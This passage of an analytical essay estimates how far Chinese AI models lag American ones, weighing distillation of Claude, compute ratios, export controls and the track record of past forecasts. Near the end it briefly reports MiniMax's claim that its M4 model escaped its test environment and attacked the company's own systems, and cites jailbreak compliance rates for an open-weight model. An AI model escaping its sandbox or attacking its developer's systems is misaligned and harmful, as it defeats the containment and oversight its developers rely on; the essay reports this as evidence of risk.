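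Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. The Institute for Progress's fourfold estimate is consistent with that, although the two estimates share some of their evidence. The experiments also differ from what Chinese developers do to Claude. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and was training much weaker models, so those models had a lot to learn. Moonshot would get less of Claude's reasoning and would be training a model that is already nearly as good as Claude.

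### The case that distillation is oversold

Distilled examples mostly get a model started on reasoning. The largest gains then come from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers can hinder it. The hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied tasks, writing checks that a model can't cheat and keeping large training runs stable, and a developer can't copy these from Claude's replies.

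A developer also doesn't strictly need the distilled examples to start. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without them. A developer can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, keep the correct answers and train on those. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts write out solutions, and Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts to do the same. On this view, Chinese developers copy American models because it is cheap and quick, and would manage without copying if they had to.

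Nathan Lambert partly agrees in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thinks distillation can bring large gains in a particular area, but he calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February "very mixed". He also points out that much distillation is routine work, in which a developer uses many tokens to have a model clean existing data and produce a few good training examples.

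This is a strong argument that Chinese progress would continue without distillation, but a weaker one that it would continue at the same speed. All the substitutes take more compute, money or time. A developer that trains on its own model's attempts has to generate and discard many wrong answers, and Chinese developers are short of the chips to do it. Distillation could therefore save a factor of four even if Chinese developers could manage without it.

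### Following without copying answers

ChinaTalk calls fast following "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to save energy. American developers pay high prices for the newest datasets and training tasks, many of which the sellers offer to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. If a follower pays a tenth as much for the same tasks, it can spend the savings on chips. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that fast following as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months.

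Followers also know what will work. Before OpenAI showed o1, developers didn't know whether training a model to reason at length would work. Afterward, several reproduced the result within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and its more speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. An American success can even determine what a Chinese company works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a person familiar with DeepSeek who thinks the company would probably be building self-driving cars if ChatGPT hadn't appeared.

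Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy what works. American developers can also use what Chinese ones publish.

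Epoch AI doesn't think better use of scarce chips explains much of why the gap is smaller than chip counts suggest, because testing new methods takes compute, which favours American developers. A shortage does push companies like DeepSeek to try risky methods that save compute, while a company with an enormous training run has more to lose if an untested method fails.

### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

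The formula assumes that both sides benefit as methods improve. If methods improve quickly, each month of lag corresponds to a larger difference in compute, so having 16 times the chips gives a shorter lead. Epoch AI's estimate that methods improve threefold a year covers only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on one scale and found a faster rate, though it was broadly consistent with earlier work. Epoch AI's later rough guess is tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

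Suppose American training compute grows 4.5 times a year:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Months per doubling of effective compute | Lag expected from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 | 15 months |
| 3 times | 3.2 | 13 months |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 9 months |
| 50 times | 1.5 | 6 months |

If the cost of a capability falls tenfold a year, distillation would have to explain only about two of the missing months, and if it falls fiftyfold, none. But using these faster estimates to argue that distillation matters less is partly circular, because they may already include its effect. Researchers measure the falling cost by finding the cheapest models that reach a capability, and some of those are cheap because their makers trained them on a stronger model's outputs. Some also score well because their makers tuned them for the tests.

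### Chips that never train a frontier model

A country doesn't use all its chips on its best model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts China three to six months behind even though it estimates that America has five times the compute, because the lead depends on how much compute a single project has. Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute by its estimate, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%.

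By these figures OpenAI has five to ten times DeepSeek's compute, or slightly more, and the formula gives an expected lag of about 7.5 to 11 months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight to ten months behind, so its lag can be explained without distillation. Z.ai's lag is shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax together, which implies a lag of at least 11 months for either of them. Yet CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as good as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, so something other than Z.ai's own compute must account for a difference of at least five months.

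American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. Suppose an American company spends half of its compute on customers and a Chinese company spends a quarter. The American company's 16-fold advantage in total compute then becomes about 11-fold for research and training, and the expected Chinese lag falls from 13 months to 11. Serving customers can therefore explain some of why the gap is smaller than the chip counts suggest, but not most of it, unless the two sides divide their compute very differently. Epoch AI's figures show that AI laboratories spent most of their compute budgets on experiments, although American companies have gained many customers since then.

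If we assume an eightfold advantage instead of 16-fold, about three months remain to be explained by distillation and other fast following combined. That is a better central guess than 6.5 months, though the plausible range is about one to seven months.

The tests may explain the rest of the discrepancy. If CAISI is right that the gap was eight months, a 16-fold advantage leaves five months to explain instead of 6.5. Epoch AI also notes that distilled models are more likely to do well on a few benchmarks than in general. But distilled models aren't always worse than their teachers. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a case where the White House's claim that such models only look comparable no longer held.

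### Who copied most, and who has the best model

The Chinese companies accused of the most distillation have not had the best models, which is some evidence that distillation does not explain most of China's progress. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report but has not had China's leading model this year. By September Alibaba's count was more than six times Moonshot's, but Moonshot had the best model. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, complained that Americans had turned the February charge against three companies into a charge against a whole country.

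The mismatch is weak evidence, for several reasons:

- Anthropic counts only the traffic to Claude that it detected, over different periods, and one long coding session may be worth thousands of short answers.
- Companies may copy more because they are behind.
- Models take months to train. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max led the Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May, and the data that Anthropic says Alibaba collected in the following months could only have helped later models.
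- Chinese developers publish their weights, so a company that never touched Claude can learn from a model that did.

Comparing skills is more informative than comparing companies. ChinaTalk observes that Chinese developers seem to have copied most in agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs tests by itself, and that this is also where they are closest to American models. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would customer demand for coding tools, which gives every developer a reason to focus on coding.

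The size of the gap over time doesn't settle the matter either. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded by former Trump officials, argues that the lag stays at a few months because Chinese developers distil each new American model. Epoch AI attributes the steady lag to a compute ratio that has probably changed little. In the formula, a constant ratio and a constant doubling time give a constant lag. Brookings argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain the narrow gap, but a narrow gap could also mean that distillation works well.

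### Two restrictions at once

American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the late summer and autumn of 2026, and the rule against renting chips took effect in November. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation and the defences work completely, the gap should eventually reach about 13 months.

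This would take time, because the gap can't grow by more than a month each month. Even if Chinese developers released nothing better, it wouldn't go from 6.5 months to 13 until at least the summer of 2027. If they improved at half the American pace, that increase would take about 13 months. A gap of seven or eight months in early 2027 would therefore be little evidence of who was right.

The defences against distillation may also fail where they matter most. Even when Claude's reasoning is hidden, a customer who uses it for coding can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, because much of this happens on the customer's own computer. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. If Chinese developers keep up in 2027, it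 could be because distillation never mattered much or because it continued despite the defences.

If Chinese developers do slow down, the cause will be hard to identify. By the formula, losing three quarters of their compute, or two doublings, would set them back 6.5 months, exactly the time the institute thinks distillation saves them. The two losses also make each other worse, because a developer that can no longer collect Claude's solutions needs more compute to find its own, while the rental rule leaves it with less.

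The timing of a slowdown could help a little in telling whether it came from losing distillation or losing chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get licences, so a slowdown before then would point towards distillation. But some of them seem to have reacted early, since Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region. The kind of slowdown could help too, because losing distillation should hurt reasoning and coding first, while losing chips should also mean smaller models, longer waits between releases and higher prices.

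ByteDance may offer the clearest comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap but hardly overtake. If ByteDance keeps to the ban, better defences at Anthropic shouldn't slow it down, but losing rented chips should. DeepSeek is nearly the opposite case. It is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which would make the rental rule matter less, and it is reportedly having trouble with American models' hidden reasoning. If DeepSeek falls back in 2027 while ByteDance keeps pace, distillation probably mattered a lot. If both fall back, chips are the likelier cause. However, two companies are a small sample, and a single good release could reverse the result.

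## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Nobody will know until well into 2027 whether losing access to chips or to distillation slows Chinese developers more, but we can already grade older predictions about them. We can take dated public statements that put a number on the gap or say when China will catch up, add whatever else the same person said on the subject, and grade them all on one scale. This is fairer than listing famous mistakes, which would prove little because people mostly remember the predictions that failed.

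Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) is the best scale for checking past forecasts because it covers the whole period since 2023. Chinese models stayed between 4 and 14 months behind on the index until the end of 2025, and Kimi K3 was still 4.4 months behind when it came out in July 2026.

### Eric Schmidt, wrong in both directions

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has commented on the gap many times since 2020. Several of his statements are too loose to grade:

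- In August 2020 he warned that China would lead the world in AI if America didn't spend billions of dollars more on research, as Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China’s “high-tech authoritarianism”*, reported. He was thinking 10 or 20 years ahead, and the condition makes the warning almost impossible to refute.
- As chairman of a government commission on AI, he told Congress that America was only one to two years ahead, according to USNI News' *U.S. Holds Slim Edge over China in Artificial Intelligence*. The commission closed in 2021, before Epoch AI's comparison begins.
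- In October 2023 he told a Harvard forum that China had not started on language models "early enough", The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported. He gave no figure. One of his reasons was that the Chinese were unfamiliar with open source, yet Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads less than two years later.
- An undated interview on Eric Schmidt's website puts China two to three years behind.

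In a Bloomberg interview in May 2024, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, Schmidt said America was ahead by "two or three years probably" and that he expected it to stay ahead for a while. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* lists China's shortage of chips among the reasons. China's lag on Epoch AI's index peaked that same month at 14 months, so his estimate was at least ten months too long. Chinese developers also needed far less than two years to reach that spring's American models. Amodei reckons DeepSeek's V3 came close to them in December.

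By November Schmidt had changed his mind. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that he said America was falling behind China. In another Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but added, "I'm now wrong". Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model had made him think that China had caught up or was very close. This time he overestimated China, since no Chinese model came closer than four months to the frontier on Epoch AI's index, then or in the following year.

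### Predictions that China would draw level

In 2025 Heim wrote that China "will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". Later in the same essay he said only that it might achieve "competitive" models, which is much easier to do. On Epoch AI's index, the first forecast was wrong by at least four months. It does better on ratings based on users' votes, where Stanford HAI (2026) calls the gap "effectively closed", although R1 briefly reached parity in February 2025, before Heim wrote.

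Heim's main point was that total compute would matter more than the best single model. Nobody can check this because he didn't say how to measure which mattered more. He also expected export controls to "bite harder" as training runs grew. The delays that anonymous sources reported at Z.ai and Moonshot in November 2026 fit that forecast.

The security company Recorded Future was more careful. On 8 May 2025 its *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put Chinese models three to six months behind, based on users' ratings and expert assessments, and said the lag was shortening. Compared with Epoch AI's average of seven months, that is one to four months too short, and the lag hasn't shortened much since. Recorded Future correctly expected Chinese models to come out ahead at times in some areas. It also thought China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" America by 2030, but didn't say how long a lead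 must last to count as sustainable.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that grades its own predictions, made a bolder one in October 2025, which its publisher, Air Street Press (2025), summarised as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." A year later, *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) graded it a hit because Kimi K3 had come first on Arena's leaderboard for building web pages. That grade seems inconsistent with an earlier State of AI Report piece, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which says a "narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and requires the result to cover broad capability.

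K3's win was narrow. According to The Decoder, it scored 1,679 on the web-page board against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, but only about 39% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, where some American models come close to 90%. By the stricter standard, the prediction failed. However, Stanford HAI says that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, which would mean that something like the predicted event had happened before anyone predicted it.

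K3 also led Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, to publish a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. K3 trailed only two models on the Artificial Analysis index, which were one and five weeks old. Their ages don't show how far behind K3 was, because it hadn't yet matched either of them.

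| Who and when | Wording | Outcome on ECI, unless stated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, May 2024 | China two or three years behind | At most 14 months behind | 10 to 22 months too long |
| Schmidt, late 2024 | "Caught up" or "very close behind" | At least 4 months behind | At least 4 months too short for "caught up"; "very close" is too loose |
| Heim, 2025 | Will likely match America this year | At least 4 months behind all year | At least 4 months too short |
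| Recorded Future, May 2025 | 3 to 6 months behind | 7 months on average | 1 to 4 months too short |
| State of AI Report, October 2025 | Chinese lab overtakes on a major leaderboard | First at web pages, third overall on Artificial Analysis | Miss by its own earlier standard |
| Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months behind | About 6 months behind | None at the low end |
| Fedasiuk, summer 2026 | "Caught up" | 4.4 months behind at K3's release | About 4 months too short |

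Huang's remark in November 2025 that China was going to win doesn't qualify, since he gave neither a date nor a measure.

The only clear underestimates of China were Schmidt's in May 2024 and that of the experts who put America three years ahead in 2022. Every clear miss since May 2024 has been an overestimate. Seven statements are too few to give a reliable rate, and Heim's would look more accurate if judged by users' votes. A plausible reason for the pattern is that most people write about the lag when a strong Chinese model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest. Even trends that look solid can reverse. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one had shrunk to 0.5% in August 2024 but was back to 3.3% by March 2026.

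### Forecasts that come due in 2027

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend lines on two indices and published forecast dates for reaching a target score on each. The target on ECI is 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Projection | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese frontier reaches 161 on ECI | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot reaches 161 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
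| Z.ai reaches 161 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | none given |
| China overtakes America on the Artificial Analysis index | late 2027 | none given |
| China overtakes America on ECI | never, on these trends | |

The first two dates are inconsistent, because if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, China will have reached it too. They differ because scaling01 drew a separate line for each company, and the line for China as a whole rises more slowly than Moonshot's.

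Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, not the 155.5 that scaling01 had assumed. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, gaining the 3.7 points needed to match Mythos Preview would take until late October, which is when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the forecast could come true early. But Mythos Preview's score could be anywhere from 158 to 166, and at 166 Moonshot would need until about March.

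Other indices give a different result for K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who tracks open-weight models, uses a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index. On this index, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, according to the Japanese-language site HeadTopics. The equivalent gap was 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1. The match with Fable 5.1 suggests that Moonshot has reached or nearly reached Mythos Preview's general level, since Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5, which scored 160 on ECI.

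EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that Moonshot's model reached that level within 93 days, but 93 days is how long Fable 5.1 had been out on 3 December. The same article puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis' main index, while Tom's Hardware puts it 18 points behind. The smaller figure fits the October scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whereas Tom's Hardware compares K3.1 Pro with the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

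A worse problem for the projection that China will overtake on the Artificial Analysis index is that the index has now changed. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro fourth on the old version, with a score of 55, but the rebuilt version put it much further behind the leader. A forecast based on a changing index should name the version. On the new one, Moonshot would need to improve unusually fast to pass Anthropic by February.

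scaling01 also predicted what would happen once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Talk of catching up would stop, because the new models would be "entirely different beasts". Both came out in early September. Seven weeks later K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the old index, as Franzen reported, so the talk did not stop. The rebuilt index, where Astra led by 11 points, supports scaling01 better.

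China could still be behind after reaching 161. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so by March 2027 it should be about 13 points above Mythos Preview. A Chinese model with the same general score as Mythos Preview might also be worse at hacking, the skill that made Mythos Preview worrying and at which K3 was much weaker. 80,000 Hours wrote in December that China was expected to have a model as good as Mythos Preview "within months", which is probably true of general ability but less certain for hacking.

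The newest Chinese release doesn't suggest a sudden jump. MiniMax presented its M4 model on 3 December. The company claims that M4 matches the best Chinese models on most tasks but admits that it lags well behind the best foreign ones, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expects American models to widen their lead in 2027. Chinese models lagged by about six months on ECI in September, so his forecast should be judged wrong if the lag is about six months or less at the end of 2027.

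### Could automated research stretch the lead?

Extending a trend line assumes that research continues at its usual speed. Anthropic expects AI models to do more and more of the work of building their successors, which could turn a short lead into a long one. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, which lead to a better model that helps design the next experiments.

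Suppose models above a certain level double the speed of research, and American developers reach this level six months before Chinese developers. In those six months, the Americans do what used to be a year's work. If Chinese research also doubles in speed when it reaches that level, the Chinese developers remain six months behind, but that gap now equals what used to be a year's work. The lag in months grows only if Chinese research speeds up less, for example because developers have too few chips to run many copies of the model. If its speed rose by half instead of doubling, the lag would grow from six months to 12 over the next two years.

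Chinese developers could also copy some of this advantage. If an American company sells access to a model that is good at AI research, anyone who can get an account can use it, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models in their own research. The company could protect its lead by keeping the model private, but it would give up the revenue from selling access.

In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 based on this reasoning. In the first, the US government tightens export controls and stops unauthorised distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't reach 2028 capabilities until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the US government does nothing or loosens its rules. Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China compensates by using AI more widely in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap AI abroad.

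Some of what Anthropic asked for happened that autumn, so the first scenario can increasingly be treated as a forecast. If the lag was six and a half months in December 2026, a 12-month lag at the end of 2028 would mean that Chinese developers had advanced at about four fifths of the American pace. A 24-month lag would mean they had advanced at less than a third of it. The 12-month lag is plausible, but the 24-month lag would require Chinese progress to nearly collapse.

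Anthropic favors the policies in its first scenario, and its scenarios leave out cases in which American policy isn't decisive. For example, when Washington loosened its rules on the H200 chip, Beijing kept Chinese companies from buying it. Chinese developers could also keep up using domestic chips even if controls tighten, and MiniMax hopes to show this with a model built to run on Huawei's chips.

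### How long could America slow down?

The length of the lead matters most to people who want to slow AI development to make it safer. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei argues that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over China. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

The arithmetic is simple as long as we measure progress in months of work at today's American pace. If America leads by L months and slows to a fraction f of that pace, while China advances at a fraction c, China catches up after:

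t = L / (c − f)

With a lead of six months and America at half pace, the answer depends heavily on what Chinese developers do:

| Chinese pace | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|
| Full pace | 12 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months |
| Half | never |

Amodei's warning assumes the case in the first row. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist if America slowed. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America, such as distilled answers, smuggled chips and purchased training tasks. When American progress slows, much of what they get from America slows too.

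ChinaTalk develops this reply for two kinds of slowdown. The first limits what American developers may use, such as their compute or their automated researchers. This would shorten America's lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Giving up half of America's compute would shorten the lead by about three months, based on the conversion behind the Institute for Progress's 13-month estimate. That is a one-time loss, but a freeze on compute would shorten the lead further every month it lasted.

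In the second kind, companies keep building but test each model for longer before releasing it. If they waited six more months, Chinese developers would lose six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably hold and might widen, so America could regulate without first getting an agreement with China. The delay would make China easy to overestimate, because most measurements use public release dates. Chinese models would seem to catch up by as much as six months even if nothing else had changed.

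The reply has two weak points. First, Chinese developers still have several months of American advances to copy, so they would close some of the gap before slowing down. Second, nobody knows how much they depend on following. If following gains them only a month, near the bottom of the plausible range, they would continue at almost full pace and Amodei's limit would apply. If it gains them six, the second row of the table is a better guide than the first. Both sides therefore have a reason to want better defences against distillation, which would lengthen the lead and show how much Chinese developers can do without answers from American models.

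### What each mistake costs

Someone who still believed Schmidt's estimate that China is two to three years behind would expect a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview between April 2028 and April 2029. Projections by scaling01 put it between December 2026 and March 2027. If the projections are right, people who have to repair software before such a model is widely available would have at least a year less than they expected. Developers can fix many bugs in that time. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

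Open weights increase the danger, because users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. At least one Chinese developer takes the danger seriously. MiniMax says that during development its M4 model escaped its test environment and attacked the company's own systems. The company weakened the public version's hacking abilities and is withholding the weights until reviewers have checked the model.

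American labs that think their Chinese rivals are years behind may also spend too little on preventing theft. The *State of AI Report* predicts that by the autumn of 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model.

The harm from overestimating China is harder to see because it consists of precautions that nobody takes. If officials believed the lead was one month when it was really six, they would think developing at half pace was safe for only two months instead of 12, and would give up ten months of extra time for safety work. Anthropic warns that developers who feel a rival close behind may also cut testing short.

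Recorded Future also draws the comparison with the missile gap, a mistake that satellite pictures corrected in 1961. President Johnson later said of that period, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor."

A better estimate wouldn't necessarily change anyone's policy. When Schmidt thought America was two to three years ahead, he warned that premature regulation could hurt its competitiveness, and Sacks drew much the same conclusion from a lead of six to nine months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead America would need before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Without such a number, people can use any lead as a reason to put off slowing down. Before the next Chinese release, officials could name the lead at which they would accept a slowdown and the lead at which they would end it.
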